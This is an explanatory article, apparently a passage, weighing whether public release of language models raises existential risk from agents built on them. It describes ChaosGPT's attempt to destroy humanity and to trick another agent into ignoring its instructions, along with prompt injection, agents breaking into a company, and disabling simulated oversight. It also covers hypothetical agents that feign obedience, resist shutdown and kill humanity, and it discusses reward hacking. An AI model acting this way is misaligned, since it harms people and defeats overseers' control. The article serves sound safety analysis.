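# Public release of language models and existential risk from the agents built on them

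## Models, agents and the forms of access

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it calculates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the process with the longer passage. This procedure can produce essays, translations and working software. A small number of companies train the most capable models, and each has to decide who else may use them. A company can keep a model for its own staff, rent out access over the internet, or publish the model so that anyone can run a copy. Outsiders with access use models to chat and to build agents, which are systems in which a model picks one action after another towards a goal and software carries the actions out. Since the first popular agents of 2023, people have argued over whether giving outsiders access to models makes it more likely that humanity will die out or permanently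 lose control of its future.

### How a text predictor becomes an agent

Training leaves a model with a fixed set of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. The models discussed here are general-purpose, so the same weights serve for tutoring, programming and drafting contracts without retraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Turning a finished model into an agent is cheap by comparison. An ordinary program called a scaffold gives the model memory, tools such as a web browser, and a loop that repeatedly prompts it for the next step.

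Take a harmless errand. Someone wants a one-page summary of the best headphones under $100, saved as a file.

1. The user types the goal. The scaffold wraps it in a longer text that lists the available commands (search the web, open a page, write a file, finish) and the exact form for requesting one, and sends the whole text to the model.
2. The model returns more text: a short plan (find reviews, compare prices, write the page) and, in the required form, a command to search for "best headphones under $100".
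3. The scaffold picks out the command and runs the search. Up to this point the model has produced a few lines of writing, and an ordinary program has acted on one of them.
4. The scaffold pastes the search results under everything that came before and sends it all back. The model now has to continue a passage that contains a goal, a plan and ten links, and a likely continuation is a command to open the first link.
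5. The loop runs on in this way until the model's output contains the command to write the file, and then the command to finish.

If cₜ is the text at step t, aₜ the model's continuation and oₜ the result of the command, then cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + aₜ + oₜ, where the plus sign means joining end to end. Apart from its training, the model has only cₜ to go on. Models accept a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job the scaffold must shorten or drop old entries, and the agent may then repeat work it has already done. What the agent can affect depends on the list of commands. If a command that transfers money is added, the agent can spend money without any change to its weights. Whoever controls the scaffold can require a person to approve commands before they run, or remove that requirement.

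### AutoGPT and ChaosGPT

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. About two weeks later, on 30 March, Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, a free scaffold that ran on OpenAI's models. According to ETCentric's *Auto-GPT Generates Social Sizzle, Ushers in Era of AI Agents*, Richards was a game developer in Scotland with his own studio, Significant Gravitas, and hoped that everyone would have "their own team of autonomous agents". Users gave the program a name, a role and up to five goals, which it pursued using web search, file storage and a long-term memory. It soon topped the list of trending projects on GitHub, the site where programmers share code.

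By default, AutoGPT stopped after each action and waited for the user to approve the next. Its documentation, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, also described a "continuous mode" that did not ask for approval. It advised against this mode because the program might run forever or take actions the user would not normally authorise. The user could end the run by pressing Ctrl+C.

A YouTube video that The Quint dates to 5 April showed "ChaosGPT", an instance of AutoGPT with five goals: to wipe out humanity, rule the world, spread chaos, control people through manipulation, and live forever. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reported that it used GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's ordinary paid interface, although GPT-4 was already out. ChaosGPT ran in continuous mode. Futurism described a log that showed its "thoughts", "reasoning", "plan" and "criticism"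 at each step. Its first plan was to search Google for the most destructive weapons, write an article about the results, and work the weapons into a long-term strategy.

ChaosGPT's search turned up the Tsar Bomba, the hydrogen bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. Its log then shows a proposal to gain power by manipulating people on Twitter, within the law. ChaosGPT tried to hand some of the weapons research to a second agent, but that agent's replies insisted on peace. A plan to trick the second agent into ignoring its instructions also failed, and ChaosGPT went back to Google. By the time of Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), its only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

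AutoGPT did poorly on harmless tasks too. It reused its own output as input, so an early mistake ruined the later steps, and it often repeated subtasks it had already finished. It was also expensive because each step was a separate paid request. At GPT-4's price at the time, 3 cents per 1,000 input tokens (roughly 750 words), an agent that sent 4,000 tokens fifty times cost $6 for input alone. But in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (2023), agents of the same design beat models trained specifically for the online tasks in the test, and did best with GPT-4. The design could therefore work on a narrow task with a good model. ChaosGPT had a vague task and the weaker model, so it is a poor guide even to what was possible that April. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) was describing agents as rapidly growing more powerful, more common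 and more important to the economy.

In the failed recruitment, GPT-3.5 powered both agents, but it produced search queries about weapons of mass destruction in one scaffold and refusals in the other. One video is weak evidence, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites several later studies as evidence that agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same model does as a chatbot. A developer that tests its model only in conversation has therefore not tested how it behaves in agents that other people build.

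### Who can do what with a model

Richards wrote his scaffold, AutoGPT, without asking OpenAI, and once the code was on GitHub, OpenAI could not take it back. But every step passed through OpenAI's servers, and AutoGPT could not work without a valid OpenAI API key. Other forms of access divide control differently. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) distinguishes seven levels, from a model that nobody outside the company can access to one whose components are all free to download. Four forms are enough for the argument about agents.

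| Form of access | Outsider can prompt it and attach tools | Outsider can fine-tune it | Outsider can copy it | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house use | No | No | No, short of theft | See, filter and stop all use, as far as its own monitoring works |
| Release to selected users | Yes, if admitted | If the developer offers it, or if users download the weights | Only if users download the weights | Choose the users; see, filter and revoke for as long as the model stays on its servers |
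| Hosted access | Yes, with an account | Only if the developer offers it as a service | No | Log and filter requests and answers, limit their number, close accounts, withdraw the model |
| Open weights | Yes, on any suitable machine | Yes | Yes | Almost nothing: it cannot see or filter private use, or recall the copies |

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. It can add abilities or remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Users can fine-tune a hosted model if the developer sells this as a service, so Brammer's description of hosted models as closed to fine-tuning is only true of those without such a service. The altered model stays on the developer's machines, and the developer can still revoke access. With open weights, users hold the model file themselves, so they can train away its refusals and run it without filters, monitoring or account bans.

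Release to selected users is less stable than its place in the table suggests. In February 2023 Meta offered its model LLaMA to researchers and approved them case by case. Brammer recounts that the weights were circulating online a week after Meta began taking requests. LLaMA was then an open-weight model in practice, though not under its licence.

A hosted model can still be copied, though not exactly, through distillation, in which an engineer trains a smaller "student" model on the answers of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot directly advance the frontier of AI capabilities, but it can spread abilities beyond the control of the company that first developed them, even if that company never publishes its model's weights.

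A developer has the most control over a model when it is used only in-house, but this is also the form of access that outsiders know least about. They may have no idea how capable the model is, what tools its agents have, or how closely anyone watches them.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future. A pandemic that killed 100 million people would rank among the worst events in history, but it would be a mass-casualty harm rather than an existential catastrophe, because nearly 99 per cent of humanity would be left alive to recover. Ordinary harm is less severe and includes fraud, stolen data and the damage a buggy agent does to somebody's computer.

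The distinction matters because most of the evidence concerns the lesser harms. In 2025, for instance, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. That bears directly on mass-casualty harm. To argue from it to extinction, one must also assume that such a weapon could kill nearly everyone, in nearly every country, and that the survivors could not rebuild, and the safeguards are not evidence for those assumptions.

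The term "loss of control" also covers outcomes that are not existential. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Only the scenarios in which regaining control is impossible are existential. If people could shut the systems down, but doing so wrecked the internet and caused a decade of economic depression, the result would be dreadful, but humanity would still have a future of its own.

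Existential catastrophes from AI fall into two kinds, according to whether any person intended the outcome. In a misalignment catastrophe, AI systems that humans no longer control cause the outcome while pursuing goals nobody meant them to have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that severe loss of control would require systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. In a malicious-actor catastrophe, people cause the outcome deliberately, using AI. They supply the harmful purpose, so the model need only be capable enough and willing to comply. ChaosGPT, had it worked, would have been a malicious-actor case even if its user had lost the power to stop it, because a person chose its goal. If the headphone agent had somehow done the same damage while preparing a product summary, that would have been a case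 of misalignment.

Release affects misuse and misalignment differently. Refusals and account bans are meant for people with bad intentions, and someone who asks an agent to buy headphones has none. That person's safety depends on the model's own tendencies and on whether anyone is monitoring the agent as it works. Keeping a model in-house shuts out most malicious actors, apart from thieves and rogue employees. It does much less about misalignment, because a misaligned model stays misaligned inside the company, where it may have better tools and more computers than any customer could afford.

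### Risk as a difference

The danger of releasing a model is therefore not the total danger from that model. It is the part that release adds:

*marginal risk = P(catastrophe if released) − P(catastrophe if kept in-house)*

P is the probability that an existential catastrophe ever happens. If P covered only the year after release, a catastrophe delayed beyond that year would count as prevented.

The second term is not zero. A developer that withholds a model from the public usually goes on using it, and in the summer of 2026 agents under test at OpenAI broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, without a public release having played a part. Outsiders may also get a model anyway, because a rival may release a comparable one or thieves may take this one. Brammer makes the same point about technical papers under the name "counterfactual possession": publishing matters less if the readers could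 have got the knowledge legitimately by another route.

Release can also change the danger inside the companies themselves. To see how, let O be a catastrophe that begins with outsiders' use of a model and I one that begins inside an AI company, and count whichever comes first, so that the two exclude each other. Then:

*marginal risk = [P(O if released) − P(O if kept)] + [P(I if released) − P(I if kept)]*

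The first bracket is what outsiders add, which most people have in mind when they worry about agents like ChaosGPT. The second is the effect of release on what the developers do internally. It could be positive if income and rivalry from public products lead companies to build stronger systems with less care, or negative if people learn from public experience with weaker agents how to control the stronger ones.

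Some invented numbers show how much the second bracket can affect the result. Suppose release raises the probability of O from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. If it also lowers the probability of I from 2.0 to 1.7 per cent, the marginal risk is −0.1 percentage points, so release makes humanity slightly safer even though it triples the risk from outsiders. If it instead raises the probability of I from 2.0 to 2.4 per cent, the marginal risk is +0.6 points, two thirds of which comes from inside the companies. Nobody has measured any of these quantities. People who agree about what outsiders could do with a released model can still disagree about whether to release it, because they have different expectations of the company that built it.

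## The case that release raises existential risk

The argument for keeping a capable model in-house is mainly about what outsiders would do with it. It has five premises:

1. Anyone with access to a capable general-purpose model can turn it into an agent.
2. Release therefore puts the model to work for more people, towards more goals and in more settings than its developer would try alone.
3. Some of those people will be malicious or careless.
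4. Some resulting agent could do irreversible harm on an existential scale.
5. Keeping the model in-house would prevent that harm, and not merely delay it or move it elsewhere.

The conclusion that release makes an existential catastrophe more likely follows only if release adds more risk than it removes, because release may also lower the risk inside AI companies.

None of the main works behind these premises defends all five for every form of release. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) list deliberately spreading uncontrolled agents as one way malicious people could use AI, but they accept hosted access to dangerous models if the provider controls the service and checks who its customers are. In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) write mostly about open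 weights, and their worked example is a chemical attack by a small group. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody should build superintelligent agents until someone finds a way to make them safe, whether or not the public gets access.

### Building the agent

Few people dispute that outsiders can build agents, since a single game developer started AutoGPT. Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on an AI's intelligence, how far it pursues goals, and its "affordances", the range of actions open to it. In their example, a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. A scaffold supplies affordances and a user's instructions supply a goal, so a released model only has to supply the intelligence.

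Even a model designed not to act could be turned into an agent. Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, which developers would train to explain observations and estimate probabilities instead of acting. Yet they concede that a bad actor could make it into an agent by asking it what to do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened, and asking again. This is the same loop as in the headphone errand. If it works on a system designed to lack agency, it should also work on commercial models, which developers are trying to make more agentic. Bengio and colleagues therefore rely on guardrails, security and law to prevent misuse, but a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its own power to enforce guardrails and security.

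It is easy to build an agent on a released model, but the argument also depends on outsiders being able to build one capable enough to threaten humanity. People still disagree about whether they could.

### More people, goals and settings

Chan and colleagues point out that even a rich company has the staff for only a few projects at a time, whereas outsiders can pursue thousands in parallel. They report that OpenAI employed 375 people in 2023 and Anthropic 160. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Most of them only chat. Outsiders who can fine-tune a model also produce new versions of it, some of them anonymously, and evaluators may not be able to keep up.

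New settings matter because a model that behaves well in every situation its developer tested can still behave badly in others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent had learned to go to that location, not to collect the coin, but nobody could tell the difference until the coin was moved. Outsiders use a model in many such new situations, and they do so in the real world.

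They also decide how much damage a mistake can do. The same report names three features of an agent's surroundings that affect the risk of losing control: how critical the systems it interacts with are, what resources it can reach, and what permissions it has. A customer service chatbot can annoy people, but an agent with a cloud computing account can rent more machines. Since nobody reviews each step, people also have fewer chances to intervene before a failure does harm.

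But the number of settings where agents are used is a poor measure of danger. Ten thousand shopping agents may be less dangerous than one agent that a developer uses to design its next model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AI research, alongside critical infrastructure, as a sensitive place to deploy AI, and AI research is work that developers do themselves.

### One chance in a million, many times over

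When many people hold a destructive technology, Hendrycks and colleagues write, "it only takes one individual to cause significant devastation." A simple calculation shows why this worries people. Suppose *n* people deploy agents based on a released model, and each has the same independent probability *p* of causing an existential catastrophe over the whole time the model is in use. One deployer avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − p, and all of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. Hence:

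*P(at least one catastrophe) = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

If 100,000 deployers each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.999999^100,000, or about 9.5 per cent. That is too high for any reasonable government to accept, even though the risk from each deployer is too small to notice.

Biotechnology offers a precedent for this reasoning. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) starts from the roughly 180,000 people who wrote five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ended civilisation, civilisation's median lifespan would be 3.8 years. Civilisation has survived for more than a decade since, which suggests that the true chance is lower or that knowledge is not enough. The paper allows for the second possibility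 by calculating that if a plague also required serious money, and only 2,755 entities could create one, the median would rise to 251 years. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) gave a median of decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about a civilisation's psychology and social life. The estimates differ so much because nobody knows how likely each capable actor is to cause a catastrophe, and because the number of capable actors depends on a guess about what would-be destroyers lack.

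The figures for AI agents are just as sensitive. All the inputs below are invented:

| Assumption | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 100,000 deployers, p = 1 in a million | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 deployers, p = 1 in a million | 63% |
| 100,000 deployers, but only 100 have an agent able to do it (p = 1 in a million for those, 0 for the rest) | 0.01% |
| 100,000 deployers, and no agent is able to do it (p = 0) | 0% |
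| 100,000 deployers; a 10% chance that p = 1 in 100,000 for everyone, otherwise p = 0 | 6.3% |

If ending humanity takes a certain level of ability, and the released model falls short of it in every scaffold anyone can write, then p is zero and the total is zero even with a billion users. The last row describes someone who does not know whether the model has reached that level. The average value of p is still one in a million, but the total is lower than in the first row because p is either zero for every deployer or above zero for all of them. The total in that row can never exceed 10 per cent, however many people get access, because that is the probability that such a catastrophe is possible at all.

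There is another reason to doubt that failures are independent: the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents with the same underlying model may fail in correlated ways. For a given p, this correlation makes it less likely that at least one agent will fail, but when one does, thousands may fail at the same time. A catastrophe that requires many simultaneous failures is therefore more likely.

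People will also have different values of p. When the individual chances are small, the total is close to their sum, so a few people can account for most of it. In the biotechnology example, giving one of the 2,755 entities a 15 per cent annual chance cuts the median lifespan from 251 years to 4.2.

With AI, the developer could be that one entity. If its own use of the model carries a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, adding the 100,000 outsiders raises the total to 27.6 per cent, so most of the risk exists without release. If release also lowered the developer's own chance to 10 per cent, perhaps because outsiders found faults that its staff had missed, the total would be 18.6 per cent, less than the 20 per cent without release. Release reduces the total risk if it brings the developer's own chance below 11.6 per cent. The number of users is therefore a strong argument against release only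 for someone who already believes that p is above zero and that the developer is much safer than the crowd.

### Who would do such a thing?

Almost nobody wants humanity to die out. Thieves need people to steal from, and most terrorists have a cause that can only succeed if some people survive. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that around 3 per cent of the population are sociopaths or psychopaths, but even people without a conscience usually want to stay alive.

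Some people have tried to cause mass destruction. In 1995 members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a toxic liquid on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, their aim was to bring about the end of the world. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what would happen if technology made it easy for anybody with basic training in biology to kill millions. Aeon's *none of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, an essay on the same hypothesis, uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the fraction of people who would choose mass destruction if it became easy, for example out of hatred or nihilism. The essay leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. No good estimate of the residual exists for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes significant uncertainty about how many people would want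 an AI to undermine human control and whether they could make it do so.

Chan and colleagues argue that the number of attackers also depends on how difficult and risky an attack is. Some people with a motive for a chemical attack don't attempt one because the effort, expense and risk outweigh what they would gain. A model that coaches them through the chemistry reduces the effort, so some of those who were close to attacking would go ahead. Governments can use such models too, and could deter attackers by catching more of them. Chan and colleagues expect this effect to be smaller, because governments mostly lack sensors in the right places and legal power over attackers abroad, and cheaper fine-tuning provides neither. They are less certain about cyberattacks, where the same models help defenders find weaknesses. Their argument concerns later models, since they thought those of 2023 were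 too weak to help with chemical weapons.

Some people might release a dangerous agent without hating anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Richard Sutton, a prominent AI researcher, as saying that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist it. This opinion about the long-term future is poor evidence that he or anyone who agrees with him would release a dangerous agent. A more ordinary worry is that people will grow fond of their chatbots and want to free them. Bengio and colleagues add that someone might give an AI the goal of preserving itself just to make it seem more human.

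The best reply to the objection is that a dangerous agent would not need a user who, like ChaosGPT's, tells it to "destroy humanity". Bengio and colleagues expect some operators to misjudge the danger, or to accept it for profit. They argue that even a careful operator with an ordinary goal could be at risk, because staying switched on and gaining resources are useful for almost any goal. An agent that pursues its goal effectively enough may therefore resist shutdown, even if nobody told it to. Other people can also take over a well-meaning user's agent through an attack called prompt injection. They hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may follow them instead of its user.

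This reply creates a problem for the case against release. If agents are dangerous whatever their users want, the developer's agents are dangerous too. Anyone who cites carelessness and misalignment to show that outsiders could cause a catastrophe must explain why the same model would be safe with the company's staff.

### From serious harm to irreversible harm

Chan and colleagues define risk as a product:

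*risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability*

Hazard is the severity and prevalence of sources of harm, exposure is how much people come into contact with them, and vulnerability is how badly people suffer when they do. Risk is the product of the three, so it is small if any one of them is small enough. The paper by Chan and colleagues deals only with hazard, so an argument about extinction that relies on it must also address exposure and vulnerability. If more groups can make nerve gas, the hazard is greater, but gas released on a train reaches the passengers and rescue workers, and nearly all of humanity has no exposure to it. Chan and colleagues may be right about their example even if the existential risk from it is practically zero.

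A contagious disease has no such limit. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the omicron variant of COVID-19, which infected one in four Americans and one in two Europeans within 100 days of its discovery. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people could already create new pathogens, and expect AI assistants to multiply that number many times over. In their view, engineered pandemics "could constitute an existential threat", though the story they use to illustrate the danger goes no further than millions of deaths. Chan and colleagues mention a counter-argument by Michael Montague, who holds that testing whether a pathogen will spread is far harder than making one. A model can help someone cause a plague merely by answering questions, so this is an argument about release but not specifically about agents.

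Bengio and colleagues describe a route to extinction that depends on agents. Humans can switch an agent off, so an agent that acts to preserve itself has a reason to take that ability away. While it is weaker than humans, its best policy is to appear obedient. Meanwhile, it could gain influence by hacking, manipulating leaders, or paying people to do jobs for it. Bengio and colleagues do not think being confined to the internet would limit it much, since a person can now run an organisation entirely remotely. A bargain between humans and the agent might last while each side needed the other, but it would not protect humans once the agent could manage without them. In the extreme case, the agent kills everyone because that is the surest way to prevent interference.

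The argument is about superintelligence, and each step requires abilities that a released model may not have. Bengio and colleagues accept that a more capable agent is more likely to escape control and can do more damage afterwards. They cite surveys in which many machine learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence above 10 per cent. These surveys record opinions about building such systems at all, so they provide no estimate of the effect of release.

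Other experts reject the premise. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, and others think monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report itself concluded, on evidence from before December 2025, that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control. Models had disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests, but agents still lost track of long tasks. OpenAI's agents have since broken into a real company, Hugging Face, which weakens the case for dismissing such behaviour as confined to the laboratory. But Hugging Face survived, and the claim that such break-ins could lead to the end of humanity is still theoretical.

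Bengio and colleagues respond to the uncertainty with the precautionary principle, under which one should assess a risk carefully before taking it if the outcome would be extremely bad and its likelihood is unknown. This is clear advice for deciding whether to build a superintelligent agent, but it is less clear for deciding whether to release an existing model, because withholding the model may also carry an unknown and extreme risk.

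### Prevented, delayed or moved

Even if an outsider's agent would have ended humanity, releasing the model raised the risk only if keeping it in-house would have prevented that outcome. Chan and colleagues consider the objection that algorithms improve, so every ability eventually becomes cheap. They cite a computer vision finding that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halves every nine months. If training GPT-4 cost $100 million, and that cost halved at the same rate, it would take about 12 years to fall to $1,000. They think society could use that time to develop broad-spectrum antivirals, for instance, or to strengthen liability law.

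The delay is shorter for people with more money. Someone with $1,000 would wait 12 years, but on the same assumptions a group with $1 million would wait only about five. Both figures also assume that no one else publishes an equally capable model first, which competition between developers makes doubtful. If there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival would publish one, and outsiders would do the same things with the rival's model, the 9.5 percentage points from the first example fall to 1.9.

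Even so, a delay can be worth having, because it reduces the probability that a catastrophe ever happens if people use the time to make themselves harder to kill. The fifth premise is therefore stronger than the argument needs. The argument only requires the harm to be less likely later than it is now. But a twelve-year delay would lower the probability very little if nobody used it to prepare.

Harm can also arise inside the company. Bengio and colleagues trace misalignment to training models to imitate humans and pursue rewards, which happens before any customer sees the model. So their paper, though it gives the most developed account of how an agent could end humanity, only weakly supports the claim that keeping a model in-house prevents the harm.

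Hendrycks and colleagues think restricting access to AI could itself be dangerous. Frightened governments might try to keep powerful AI in the hands of a trusted few, who could then use it to watch everyone else, suppress dissent and stay in power. Dictatorships have often fallen when the dictator died or officials stopped cooperating, but AI does not die, and it could do much of the officials' work. If such a regime lasted forever, it would be an existential catastrophe. Similar worries lead some people to reject the case for keeping models closed. Chan and colleagues name Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and Jeremy Howard among those who think openness is the best answer to the risks of these models. Howard in particular fears the gap in power between people with direct access to the best models and everyone else.

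To limit both dangers, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that developers offer dangerous abilities only through cloud services, to customers whose identity they have checked, and publish weights only after showing that the risk of catastrophe is minimal. The identity checks are meant to find and turn away the few users with a large p in the calculation above. They might stop a known extremist, but a careless user with a clean record would pass.

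## The case that agents built from language models are easier to control

A careless user is much less dangerous if the agent reliably does what the user meant. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that a language model inside a scaffold is more likely to do this than other kinds of powerful AI. Two philosophers, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), make the most detailed argument for this view in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They discuss only catastrophes caused by misalignment, not by malicious actors, and assume that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean an agent that can make and effectively pursue complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals.

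### Goals written as sentences

Language agents, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call them, keep their goals, beliefs and plans in text files, in ordinary English. Their examples include AutoGPT and, described most fully, the residents of Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident begins with a short written biography. The scaffold records the resident's observations in a file, which soon becomes unwieldy, so the language model scores the entries for importance and picks out the relevant ones. The model also draws general conclusions from the entries and adds them to the file. Each day it writes a plan, which it can revise as things happen. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running for local office, and by evening the whole town was talking about his chances. Anyone could have read in the file why Sam was canvassing his neighbours.

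Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast this design with agents that learn everything by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for some of them, and adjusts its weights to collect more. This training can go wrong through reward misspecification, where the reward fails to capture what the designer wanted. Researchers who wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent turned the red brick upside down, which raised its underside without stacking anything. The designer of a language agent would just write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and any good language model can recognize that flipping the brick over doesn't follow that instruction.

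Even a well-chosen reward can teach an agent the wrong goal, a problem called goal misgeneralization. The agent that went to the coin's old location is one example. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys in a setting with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to a setting with many keys and few chests, it opened chests but also collected keys as if they were worth having for their own sake. An agent that confuses means with ends in this way might also come to want power for its own sake. A language agent that has read that keys are for opening chests should plan to fetch only as many as it needs.

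The last problem is uninterpretability. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that live commentators thought was a mistake but that proved pivotal to its victory. Its network contained no sentence that explained the move. A language agent writes its plan down before acting on it, so an observer can object in time. Anyone who watched the ChaosGPT video, for example, could follow what it planned to do next. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the model which writes the plan is as opaque as any other neural network, but they reply that human brains are opaque too, and people still predict each other by asking for reasons.

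The weak point is the language model itself, because it is also produced by training. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's list of training failures includes language models. Models trained on human approval tend to tailor their answers to what they expect the user to think. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to give helpful answers to harmless questions, but InstructGPT also explained how to steal without getting caught. So even if the goal file is clear, the model that interprets it may have learned something slightly different.

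Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine an extreme version, a "GPT-10" that has developed goals of its own and secretly serves them while planning a Valentine's Day party. They doubt that it could do this. Nobody tells the model that its answers steer an agent, and its weights do not change while the agent runs. To pursue a long plan, it would have to leave itself notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them. As a further precaution, an older model such as GPT-4 could grade each plan for danger and stop the agent if a plan failed the check. They also suggest improving agents' memory and tools while keeping the underlying model at roughly GPT-4's level.

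### From 10 per cent to 0.05 per cent

To estimate how much all this matters, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, who broke the risk from power-seeking AI into a chain of claims. They use the last four, and revise Carlsmith's probabilities in two ways:

| Claim (each assumes AGI and the claims above it) | Carlsmith | Strong revision | Modest revision |
|---|---|---|---|
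| AGI that is acceptably unlikely to seek power is much harder to build than AGI that performs as well without that assurance | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some AGI systems meet inputs that cause them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four (product) | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

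The first probability falls because designers can state goals in English and add constraints such as "Do not harm humans". The second probability falls for the same reason, since fewer inputs should set off power-seeking. The third falls because people, or weaker AI systems, can spot a dangerous plan in the files and disable the agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call the first and third reductions "very substantial" and the second "moderate". In the strong revision, a very substantial reduction divides the probability by ten and a moderate one divides it by two. In the modest revision, a very substantial reduction cuts the probability by half and a moderate one cuts it by a quarter.

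Every number in the table is a judgement, since Carlsmith's four are his own estimates and no experiment fixes the size of the reductions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say they find precise probabilities difficult to assign and offer the calculations as illustrations. The strong revision divides the risk by 200 and the modest one by about five, so the result depends more on what "very substantial" means than on anything in the argument about Lego bricks. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini summarise the reduction as about one order of magnitude, which is closer to the modest revision.

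The revised figures also include a forecast, because they reflect how likely people are to build language agents at all. Suppose that AGI takes this readable form with probability *q*, that the risk is then *r*, and that any other kind of AGI carries Carlsmith's 10 per cent:

*total risk = q × r + (1 − q) × 10%*

Even if readable agents were perfectly safe (r = 0), q would have to be at least 81 per cent for the total to fall to 1.9 per cent, and at least 99.5 per cent for it to fall to 0.05 per cent. The strong revision therefore requires near-certainty about what kind of AI people will build.

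Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect language agents to beat their rivals because they think that such agents are more capable and easier to use, and that governments, companies and consumers all prefer systems they can understand. But they say this forecast could fail if language agents do badly at tasks that require know-how or experimentation and reinforcement learning does better, since investors would then have a reason to fund reinforcement learning.

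### Would the steps stay readable?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2023) took a similar view in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He attributed most of the concern about an AI takeover to end-to-end optimization, which means training a whole system on its results without regard to how it gets them. An agent like AutoGPT instead takes each step because a person who understood the goal would rate it highly. Nobody has to reduce the goal to something measurable, so there is less pressure towards reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Christiano thought such agents could become as useful as humans before serious reward hacking appeared.

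Christiano also argued that with better scaffolds, a weaker model can reach the same level of ability. He tied the risk that a model will learn to deceive its trainers to the complexity of whatever they optimize end to end, so a small model in a good scaffold should be safer than an equally capable large model working alone. He was less confident that faster progress on agents would be good overall, since it would attract more investment in AI. He tentatively guessed that it would be, but he strongly discouraged anyone from pursuing it as a way to improve safety.

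Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish, replied that the safety came from one way of building agents and that developers would probably abandon it. Breaking a job into readable parts hardly improved performance at the time, and AutoGPT did not really work. He expected developers to train models end to end in complicated environments until they could plan far ahead without a scaffold to spell out the steps. He thought these models would still be language-model agents but would be very hard to audit or align. He also predicted that the reasoning that models write down would become a less faithful record of how they reach their answers.

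Christiano replied that language models performed best when they imitated the steps of human reasoning, and guessed that end-to-end training would add little. He offered to bet that the gap between a model's immediate answers and its answers after written reasoning would keep growing. The disagreement was mostly about what developers would do, that is, about q.

### Cheating and less readable reasoning

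Christiano was right that written reasoning would matter more, but developers achieved this largely through reinforcement learning, as Habryka had expected. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, they have trained models to reason at length in writing and rewarded them for correct results, at first mainly on mathematics and programming problems and later on longer tasks that involve using tools. The models still reason in words, but the training selects for whatever wording leads to a rewarded result, whether or not a human would have reasoned that way.

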